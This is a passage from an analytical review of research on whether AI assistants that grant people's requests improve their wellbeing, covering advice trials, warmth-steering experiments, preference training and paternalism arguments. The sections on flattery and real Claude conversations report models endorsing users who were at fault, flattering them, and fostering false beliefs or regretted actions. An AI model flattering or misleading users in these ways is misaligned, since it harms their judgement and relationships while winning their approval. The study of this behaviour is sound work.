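Robinson and Berridge devised the theory to explain drug addiction, but think it may also fit some people who gamble, eat or use pornography compulsively. They don't think it fits most people who try drugs, many of whom can stop. Some evidence suggests that everyone experiences milder effects. In one study, happy or angry faces shown too briefly for people to notice changed how much they wanted a drink. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the brain's circuits for liking are small and fragile compared with those for "wanting",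 which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

However, most requests to an assistant express a different kind of desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes cue-driven "wanting" from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a conscious goal and could say what it is. The accountant's wish for a job in London is of the ordinary kind, since it lasted two months and didn't depend on having an advertisement in front of her. The theory fits better when someone asks an assistant at midnight to place one more bet, especially since rats find a cue that brings a reward half the time more attractive than one that always does. The experiments establish that the drive to get something need not match the pleasure of having it, but not that the two often differ for long-considered plans.

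### Wealth, fame and friendship after college

Perhaps people choose the wrong kind of goal. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Goals such as personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and physical health tend to meet these needs, and the theory calls them *intrinsic*. It calls money, fame and an attractive image *extrinsic*, because people usually want them for the sake of something else. It therefore predicts that someone who wishes to be rich can get her wish and be no better off.

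Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009), in *The path taken*, tested this on 147 Americans one and two years after they graduated from college. The graduates rated from 1 to 7 how important each goal was to them and how far they had attained it. They also reported their wellbeing (life satisfaction, self-esteem and positive feelings) and ill-being (anxiety, negative feelings and physical symptoms such as headaches).

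The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each type of goal while holding the other constant. Graduates who scored one SD higher on attainment of intrinsic goals scored 0.77 SD higher on wellbeing and 0.66 SD lower on ill-being. The same difference in attainment of extrinsic goals was associated with 0.38 SD more ill-being and no difference in wellbeing. When the researchers looked at changes over the year, progress on intrinsic goals was again associated with better wellbeing and less ill-being. Progress on extrinsic goals was not associated with wellbeing, and its association with ill-being was not statistically significant.

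The University of Rochester (2009), where the researchers worked, overstated the study's findings when it announced that progress towards money, looks or admiration can make a person less happy. The raw correlation between attaining these extrinsic goals and wellbeing was slightly positive, averaging 0.19. The average correlation with ill-being was only 0.03, and none of the nine correlations behind it was significant. The harm appears only when the model compares graduates who had done equally well on intrinsic goals. Results also differed among the three extrinsic goals. Graduates who felt more admired were somewhat more satisfied with their lives and had more positive feelings, while having more money was unrelated to either.

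Hardly any of these people were rich or famous, either. Their average score for attaining wealth was 2.3 out of 7, and even a score one standard deviation higher, about 3.4, would be below the midpoint. Most of them didn't badly want wealth, since they rated the importance of money at 3.8 on average and that of close relationships at 6.8. The study therefore offers little evidence about people who badly want to be wealthy and succeed.

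Niemiec and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't show which factor influences the other. An anxious graduate may find it harder to keep friends, or may judge the same friendships more harshly. Harsher judgement probably affects intrinsic goals more, because whether people have deep relationships depends partly on how they feel about them, while a low mood is less likely to distort what they report about their bank balance. This may explain some of the 0.77 figure.

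Lottery studies avoid these problems when measuring the effect of money, and people who won large prizes in Sweden were more satisfied with their lives. The two findings can both be true, because lottery winners don't have to work long hours for their money. Niemiec and colleagues suggest that pursuing money or fame may crowd out other parts of life, and cite a study in which employees who cared most about extrinsic rewards reported more conflict between work and family. If that is the explanation, the accountant would benefit from the salary itself, but might be no better off after doing the work to earn it.

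### Knowingly choosing less happiness

All these explanations assume that she was trying to be happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested that assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six.

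Economists asked 2,699 people which option they would choose and which they expected to make them happier. The participants were from three groups: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of Americans who answered by telephone, and students at Cornell University. On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. Those who chose differently on a given question usually favoured the same option.

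| Choice | People asked | Chose against their own prediction | Most common reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Americans by telephone | 8% | 7% took the income |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell students | 24% | 23% took the income |
| Living near friends or more income | Denver patients | 16% | 14% took the income |
| Low rent or a short commute | Denver patients | 16% | 11% took the low rent |
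| Following an interest or a practical career | Cornell students | 38% | 35% took the career |
| An apple or an orange | Cornell students | 5% | None |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. People have little reason besides enjoyment to prefer one fruit to the other, so they should pick the one they expect to enjoy more, and nearly all did. In all seven scenarios that involved money, people were more inclined to choose the money than to think it would make them happier. The accountant, who could have had a shorter commute and more time with her friends, made a similar choice.

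To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.46 points in how strongly they favoured an option, on a six-point scale. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for one's family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness predicted choices better than the other eleven aspects combined. But it was least accurate for the kinds of decision that students had named as important in their own lives, such as choosing between an interest and a career. These are also the decisions in which a mistaken wish would do the most harm.

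How often people chose against their predictions also depended on the measure of happiness. In Denver, they did so 17% of the time when asked about feeling happy in a typical week, but only 11% of the time when asked about satisfaction with life. If people care more about having a life they approve of than about pleasant feelings, some granted wishes should raise life satisfaction without improving mood much, as large lottery prizes did in Sweden.

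These choices were hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up sleep when they don't actually have to. The same four economists later studied a real decision with years of consequences, medical students' choice of where to train as doctors. *Happiness Isn't Everything*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with one of the four, Alex Rees-Jones, again concludes that people often knowingly give up the more pleasant option for something else they care about.

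### How much of the gap is error?

Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any choices they had made against their own predictions of what would make them happier. Only 7% said such choices were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. If those shares apply evenly to the choices that go against expected happiness, about 17 in every 100, then between one and four of the 17 are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. The rest look like deliberate trades of happiness for purpose, status, family or money.

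Part of the gap may arise because people who answer both questions side by side think they ought to give different answers. When the researchers asked each person only one of the questions, the average difference between what people chose and what they thought would make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so perhaps a third of the difference came from asking both.

On the other hand, people may not recognise their own mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that when people choose, they give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. Someone who does this would think she was being sensible and would not report an error. Hsee's group treats choices that go against expected happiness as mistakes, which assumes that people should aim for happiness. A hedonist could agree and call the whole gap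 between people's choices and their expected happiness an error about their own welfare, but a desire theorist would count very little of that gap as error, since people who wanted the career got it.

Even a deliberate trade-off may depend on a person's current circumstances. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier and healthier lives. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. An accountant who has had more success than friendship might therefore put success first, but weigh the two differently after a few years of a different life.

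All these figures compare what people choose with what they *predict* will make them happy, so they leave out errors in the prediction itself. Some of the 83 people in 100 who choose what they expect to be happier with are wrong, but Benjamin and colleagues could not count them because nobody in their surveys went on to live with either option. The forecasting experiments don't give this number either, because they measure how far people misjudge a feeling, not how often that leads them to choose the worse option. The Kenyan trial of aid programmes against cash came closer to a test, and it found no discernible link between getting the preferred option and wellbeing. Errors of prediction could therefore be more common than the one to four in 100 that people recognise in their own choices, but no study here shows how common they are.

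## What trials of AI assistants have found

Trials of AI assistants have an advantage over surveys about hypothetical choices because participants receive the help and live with the results. But none of the main trials compares carrying out people's requests with using the same effort to help them in another way. The longest lasted about a month, and in all of them the AI only talked to people and did not act on their behalf. The trials do test whether AI advice makes people feel better, and whether the kind of AI people rate highly is good for them.

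### Twenty minutes of advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Everyone chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. They then chatted for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was among the most popular models at the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight, the model discussed the person's problem. These groups differed in how much the model's instructions stressed safety, how concrete its advice was meant to be, and whether it had access to the person's details. The ninth, a control group, talked about a hobby or interest instead.

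Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, which discussed hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the AI's suggestions. People followed advice to take large or hard-to-reverse steps about as often as advice to take small ones. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

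The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on matters such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, which is not a detectable difference. The early gap isn't surprising, since one group had just spent 20 minutes on something that troubled them and the other on something they enjoyed. But if the researchers had measured wellbeing only straight after the conversation, they would have concluded that talking about hobbies was better for people.

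How large a benefit could the trial have missed? One unit on a score like this is usually close to one SD, so the interval leaves room for an advantage of about 0.04 SD over hobby talk. Suppose that the advice helped only those who followed it, and that hobby talk did nothing. The benefit to each follower could then be about

0.04 / 0.756 ≈ 0.05 SD.

That is small compared with the 0.13 to 0.18 SD that cash transfers add to happiness or life satisfaction in poorer countries. But 20 minutes with a chatbot costs almost nothing, so even a gain that small might be worth having.

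The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to the AI was better than not talking to it. Luettgau and colleagues describe a lift that came after the conversations and was gone by the follow-up. But people's answers can change over time for reasons unrelated to the help they get, as they did in the Nairobi trial of time-saving services.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. The same thing happened in the hobby group, where the difference was 0.17, so the advice may not be the cause. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that some people were already ready to make changes or tended to give positive answers. Giving the model a person's details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05, but only to the level of the hobby group.

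An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. They made up about 6–8% of every group, including the hobby group. This is reassuring about a single short conversation, but a second AI model screened every reply and blocked any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

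Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum for people who struggle with self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared the forum's best replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which were which. They ranked both models above the most popular human reply, and the gap was wider when they judged likely long-term benefit. However, nobody tried the advice. Even when experienced people expect advice to help and most recipients say they followed it, the recipients may feel no better a few weeks later.

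The trial also tested advice rather than granted wishes. If the accountant had taken part, she might have asked how to find a better-paid job. Three weeks later she would have been rewriting her CV, with no offer and no experience of London. The researchers would have recorded that she had followed the advice and felt much the same, which would be little evidence of whether a better-paid job would be good for her. The trial comes closest to testing whether a form of help does less good than another use of the same time, and 20 minutes on a person's problem and 20 minutes on her hobby had equal results.

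### A month with a warmer or colder AI

People can also want something from the conversation itself, such as company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of varying how much an AI behaves like a friend. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose inner workings are open to researchers.

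A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out a reply. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and personal and the other formal and distant, to find a pattern of numbers that separates the two styles. Adding this pattern as the model works makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The researchers could also add or subtract half of the pattern for a weaker effect. Users can easily persuade a model to drop a written instruction to be friendly, but when the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, the altered model's style hardly changed.

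A trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of an AI assistant, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated UK policy. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

| Outcome | Warm versions' lead over cold ones |
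|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session (0–100) | 11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session (0–100) | 4 points |
| How helpful the AI was (0–100) | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | 10 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | 6 points |
| Intention to seek AI company in future (0–100) | 6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
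| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

The lead in being engaging shrank by more than half, which looks like adaptation, but only part of it was. Scores for the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while scores for the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, the gap therefore closed by

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 6.8 points.

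Just under half of that came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones. A person's preference in the first conversation poorly predicted their preference a month later. This matters because developers often train models on ratings of short, early conversations.

Warmth did not improve emotional health, scored mainly on wellbeing, anxiety and depression. The interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so the trial rules out all but very small effects in either direction. The warm versions improved people's mood straight after each conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

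The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who had discussed emotional topics were no worse off than this group, while those who had debated policy were better off. If that comparison is fair, talking to the AI about feelings did no harm, but debating policy did some good. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

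These results come from paid participants who used an AI for five to ten minutes a day. Someone who spends hours a day with an AI companion may see less of her friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people, though this link could also arise because people with little company turn to AI. In the four-week trial, warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness or social contact, but so little daily use probably couldn't displace much social contact.

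### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, the result that most resembles findings from addiction research. They estimated each person's trend in liking from ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was after each session, and the trend in wanting from weekly reports of how sad the person was that the conversations had finished. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

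| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% | 41.1% |
| Total | 68.2% | 31.9% | 100% (rounded) |

These percentages cover everyone in the trial, including people who talked to the coldest version. Only the direction of each trend counted, so the 23.0% includes someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 and whose sadness rose from 10 to 11. The method also pulls each person's trend towards the average, and because average sadness rose, someone whose answers stayed flat could still count as wanting the AI more.

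A group of this size would appear even if wanting and liking had nothing to do with each other. Sadness rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so chance alone would put about

0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28%

of them in both groups. The actual figure is lower because the two usually moved together. The 23.0% is therefore not evidence that a month with an AI separates wanting from liking.

Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so the question had a different meaning by then. A better test would be whether people came back without being paid. The closest thing to this was a choice at the end, when participants could finish or spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% chose to say goodbye, which may show attachment, politeness or curiosity.

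The comparison between versions is more informative, because people were assigned to versions at random. People given a warm version were more likely to fall into the 23.0% group than people given a cold one. Kirk and colleagues report the difference as a "number needed to harm" of 23, a measure from medicine. It means that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into the group. That is a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Their other figures imply that the group included about 25% of people with a warm version and about 21% of people with a cold one.

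A "case" here is someone with a particular pair of trends, not someone who has become dependent on AI. The evidence is also borderline. Chance alone would produce an increase this large about 2.5% of the time. The usual test also counts decreases of the same size, which doubles the figure to 5%, the conventional limit for significance.

The result was stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm version, which is closest to how people use AI companions. An estimated 27% of them showed the pattern, compared with about 18% of people who debated policy with a cold version. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so warm, personal conversation probably makes the pattern somewhat more common. Nothing in the trial shows that the pattern lowers wellbeing, at least within a month.

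### Flattery

Making the model warmer also made it more *sycophantic*, or more inclined to flatter users and agree with them too readily. On a standard test, Kirk and colleagues' model gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at its coldest setting and 89% at its warmest, although these settings were more extreme than any in the trial.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across several kinds of question, 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular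 human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that was either supportive or critical.

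People whose AI had taken their side in a real conflict were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in imagined disputes, perhaps because people have less invested in a story about someone else. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those whose AI had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had supported them.

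Yet people preferred the AI that took their side. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right they felt, so agreement seems to have mattered more than warmth. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those told that an AI had, but it influenced them no more.

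Someone who asks whether she was in the wrong presumably wants to know. An AI that always tells her she was right has not fulfilled that wish, even if she gives it five stars. Her request and her rating are both stated wants, and here they conflict. Trial participants often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest, so she may believe she got the impartial opinion she asked for and not notice the conflict.

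The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because every AI either supported or criticised the user, and the criticism itself may have made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply but found that people often read it as agreement. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not whether anyone actually apologised.

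The researchers suggest that flattered users may end up worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but they did not test this, because they had no group that went without advice and did not measure wellbeing over time. Some participants with real conflicts may have been in the right, and persuading them to apologise would not obviously have helped them. Still, flattery could do lasting harm if it leads people to lose friends or partners. People adapt much less to having a partner than to many other changes, and the same may be true of losing a friendship that an apology would have saved.

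### What users rate highly in real conversations

People behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and trials can't ethically tempt them into serious mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked with summaries.

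The researchers searched for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace her values with the AI's, or lead her to act against her values. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the researchers, gives an example similar to the accountant's case. After talking to Claude about whether to quit her job, someone begins to put title and pay ahead of creative fulfilment, although fulfilment is what she really cares about.

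About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Claude was mostly doing what people asked. Users typically wanted it to tell them what to do, judge someone's character or write a personal message, and they accepted the result with little argument. The researchers grouped together about 50 cases in which people had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't theirs. These cases are among the clearest examples of an assistant doing what people asked and leaving them worse off by their own account.

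Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

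The likely reason is that people can only mark down a harm they have noticed. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the AI has shown her the truth. Part of this contrast comes from the method, however, because the researchers often identified actions against a person's values by her expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are bound to rate it badly.

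The study can't show that users prefer risky replies to safer ones, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, and found signs of regretted or misguided action in only about one in 5,600. The true rate could be much higher, because most people who regret following an AI's suggestion probably never go back to tell it.

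### Help with practical tasks

Many requests have nothing to do with feelings or relationships. Software development alone came up in about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and it carried hardly any of the risks they were looking for. This is where fulfilling requests should most clearly help people.

Suppose the accountant must reconcile a client's accounts, which would take her three hours. An assistant does it in 15 minutes, and she spends another 30 checking the result. This saves her two and a quarter hours on a job she had to do anyway. Most of the reasons people ask for the wrong things don't apply here, because she didn't have to predict how the finished accounts would make her feel, and she can see whether they balance.

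Evidence from real use supports this, though none of it comes from a randomised trial. Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations from April and May 2026, with about 250,000 for each project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared how long coding tasks took against Claude's guess at how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones.

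METR compared Claude's time estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. The correlation doesn't show that the estimates were right on average, since doubling every estimate would leave it just as strong but make the savings look far too large. A constant exaggeration would matter less when comparing models, so the finding that newer models save more time is more reliable than any figure for how much they save. Some of the time counted as saved may also not have been, because people with an assistant take on jobs they would otherwise have left undone.

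A group at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude, and usually adapted what it produced instead of using it word for word. But in more than half of the conversations, people handed over practical tasks that affected others or were hard to undo, especially when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. Someone who asks for help with a contract may be unable to tell whether the help is any good.

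An Oxford group found that users seemed satisfied when Claude simply helped, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Satisfaction is a reasonable sign that the accountant got what she needed when she asks for help with a spreadsheet. It is a much weaker sign when she asks about a quarrel with her sister, because an AI that disagrees with her may help her more.

Saving people time doesn't necessarily improve their lives, either. In Nairobi, working mothers who received time-saving services for three weeks gained no more in wellbeing than those who received nothing. The accountant will benefit from the two and a quarter hours she saves if she spends them with friends or on work she finds more worthwhile. If her firm gives her another client instead, the firm may get most of the benefit.

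### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in all these trials. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models even then. Results about how models behave are the most likely to be out of date. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined from one generation to the next, though it has not disappeared. Kumar and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but their raters scored it lower on nearly everything else. A less flattering model may therefore be less popular, even among people who give advice as part of their work.

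Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from Llama's normal manner to the moderately warm version of Llama, which produced the most attachment.

Results about people should last longer. People will probably still like being told they are right by a newer model, and still tire of charm that impressed them at first. How much this affects their lives is less certain. A better model might give advice that does improve wellbeing, and one that remembers months of conversations might tailor its advice more closely to each person. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a few personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice, so a long memory could make both good and bad advice more influential.

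About a quarter of the people who discussed a problem with GPT-4o did not report following its advice. Some may have forgotten, but others may have thought about it for a few days and decided against it. Newer assistants can do more of the work themselves, and one that sends an application or a message as soon as people ask gives them less time to change their minds.

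## Stated wants as the target

When an assistant sends off an accountant's job application as soon as she asks, it is acting on her stated want. Other people's stated wants also affect what it does, because its developer used their ratings to shape how it answers requests in general. These can conflict with hers, as when she asks for a frank opinion and gets the flattery that raters liked.

### From choices to scores

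*Preference-based training* adjusts an AI model so that it gives the answers people rate or choose above others. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick one. The developer gives every answer a score, chosen so that the scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, and then adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. (Some methods skip the scores and adjust the model directly.) The standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference *d* between their scores:

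P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%.

Suppose the accountant is moving to London and asks about a flat in an outer suburb. Answer A calls the journey to her office easy. Answer B warns that it often takes 75 minutes. A hundred people who are looking for flats compare the two answers, and 73 prefer A. Turning the formula round gives A's lead:

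*d* = ln(73 / 27) ≈ 1.0

All hundred take a flat like this one. After a month of commuting they compare the answers again, and only 18 prefer A. A's lead is now ln(18 / 82) ≈ −1.5. Training would make the model give more answers like A if it used the first set of choices, and more like B if it used the second. The formula works equally well for both sets, so the developer has to decide when to ask people which answer they prefer.

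Adding 10 points to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference matters. The scores therefore can't show whether either answer left people better off than no answer. A large lead also doesn't mean a large benefit. If 99 people in 100 prefer the neater of two covering letters, that letter leads by ln(99) ≈ 4.6 points. This is a far larger lead than either answer about the flat has, although the choice of flat matters much more.

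### The argument for doing as people ask

People are often wrong about what will make them happier, so why build an assistant that does what they say? The usual argument has four premises:

- People generally know their own circumstances better than anyone else does.
- If a request turns out badly, they can revise it.
- Making decisions and having others respect them is part of running one's own life.
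- An assistant that overrides requests may be mistaken, or may serve the company that made it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill used similar premises in the nineteenth century to argue against interference by governments and public opinion. The economist Robert Sugden has developed a modern defence. *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (Sugden, 2018) describes paternalism as treating an adult as a guardian would treat a child. Sugden quotes Mill's principle that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

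Mill's principle is about compulsion, and he thought people were free to warn each other and even press unwelcome advice. The principle therefore counts against an assistant that secretly applies for different jobs on the accountant's behalf, but not against one that tells her about London rents before it applies. Refusing to help falls somewhere in between. It hardly restricts her if she can send the application herself in ten minutes, but restricts her a good deal if she does everything through the assistant.

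Sugden's own argument is about opportunity. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he imagines a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can prefer a larger one without knowing whether she will eventually spend it on a cruise, care or rehoming stray dogs, and an adviser can recommend it without judging what matters in her life. By analogy, an assistant that does whatever the accountant asks gives her more opportunities, and nobody has to prove that each request is good for her.

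Sugden puts opportunity before welfare, so evidence that granting people's wishes doesn't make them happier doesn't refute him. But for the same reason, his argument can't show that an obedient assistant leaves people better off.

### How well the premises hold up

Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows vastly more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, while outsiders have to rely on general assumptions. The accountant knows things that no assistant could find out unless she told it, such as how much she would miss her sister. But people often consult an assistant about things they don't know, such as employment law or rents in an unfamiliar city. Someone can also know her circumstances without knowing how a change will feel, which may be why the Kenyans who got the kind of aid they preferred seemed no better off for it. Mill made exceptions, such as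 education, which he thought people often want least when they need it most.

Revising a request works well when the results arrive quickly and are easy to undo. She can ask again if the assistant formats a spreadsheet badly. But if it helps her leave Leeds, the losses may build up slowly, and her old firm may have filled her post by the time she notices them. She may also be slow to admit a mistake. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their original preference was weak, and that they persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested. So her never revising the request would be only weak evidence that it was a good one.

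The premise about running one's own life does not depend on the accountant being right, so the evidence on happiness threatens it less than the other premises. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if another way would be better in itself. But the premise doesn't settle how much an assistant should do for her. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo argue that Sugden's standard is an improvement but needs more psychology. Sugden reads them as saying that agency involves feeling competent as well as free. An assistant that writes every difficult letter could leave the accountant in charge of her life but less confident that she could manage it alone.

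Whether overriding requests would do more harm than good depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that 4 requests in 100 are mistakes, about the top of the range that the Cornell students' answers implied for their own choices, and that an assistant detects 80% of mistakes but also wrongly objects to 10% of sound requests. In 100 requests, it would override 3.2 mistakes and 9.6 sound requests, so three-quarters of its interventions would be wrong. If 30 requests in 100 were mistakes, it would override 24 mistakes and 7 sound requests, and more than three-quarters of its interventions would be right. Since nobody knows the true share, this supports caution about overriding people, except where a mistake would be so harmful that even a small chance of preventing it justifies many needless refusals.

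The worry about the company's interests is reasonable too. A company could have its assistant steer the accountant towards an employer that pays for referrals and call this looking after her. Requiring the assistant to do what she asks would make this easier to detect, since she could compare her request with what it did. But the company still chooses which ratings to train on, and it can profit by influencing what she asks for.

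### When a person's wants conflict

Fulfilling someone's stated wants is harder when they conflict. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both are stated wants, and the assistant can't follow one without overriding the other.

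Sugden would generally side with the later want. In one of his examples, he plans on Friday to spend a sunny Saturday on chores, but then goes to the beach for a crab sandwich at a café. The café's owner has seen the forecast and bought extra crab for people who didn't yet know they would want it. Sugden thinks she has done him a service by catering for the want he turned out to have. He recommends that people think of themselves as a "continuing person" who accepts all her choices, past and future, as her own. Such a person has reason to welcome a market that lets her buy what she wants when she wants it.

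A model that Sugden developed with Ben McQuillin illustrates this. Everyone starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for all other goods, and consumes them over two periods. In the first period, people give money a weight of 0.75 and wine a weight of 0.25, and they plan as if these weights will not change. In the second period, the weights are reversed. If no traders carry wine between periods, prices adjust so that everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period. If there are traders, people sell them wine in the first period and buy it back in the second. As a result, people consume 0.75 units of money and 0.25 of wine in the first period, and the reverse in the second.

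Each outcome's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of its quantities, each multiplied by its weight. The logarithm makes each extra glass worth less than the one before. The scores are negative because the quantities are below 1, and a score closer to zero is better.

| How people judge the outcome | No traders | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both periods, by their first-period weights | −0.69 | −0.84 |
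| Second period only, by their second-period weights | −0.69 | −0.56 |

With traders, everyone gets what he wants when he wants it. By the standards people had at the start, they end up worse off than they would have been without traders, though the second period goes better by their later standards. An assistant that serves each want as it arises acts like the traders, so whether it leaves someone better off depends on whether one judges by her earlier or later wants.

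Sugden claims only that traders give people more opportunities. Even so, *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that his standard assumes people who are unsure of their future wants will reject any form of self-constraint. Alice accepts some self-constraint, as does anyone who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes. In his reply to critics, Sugden concedes that he said relatively little about people who admit to problems with self-control and may have been too quick to assume they are rare.

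### Ratings given too early

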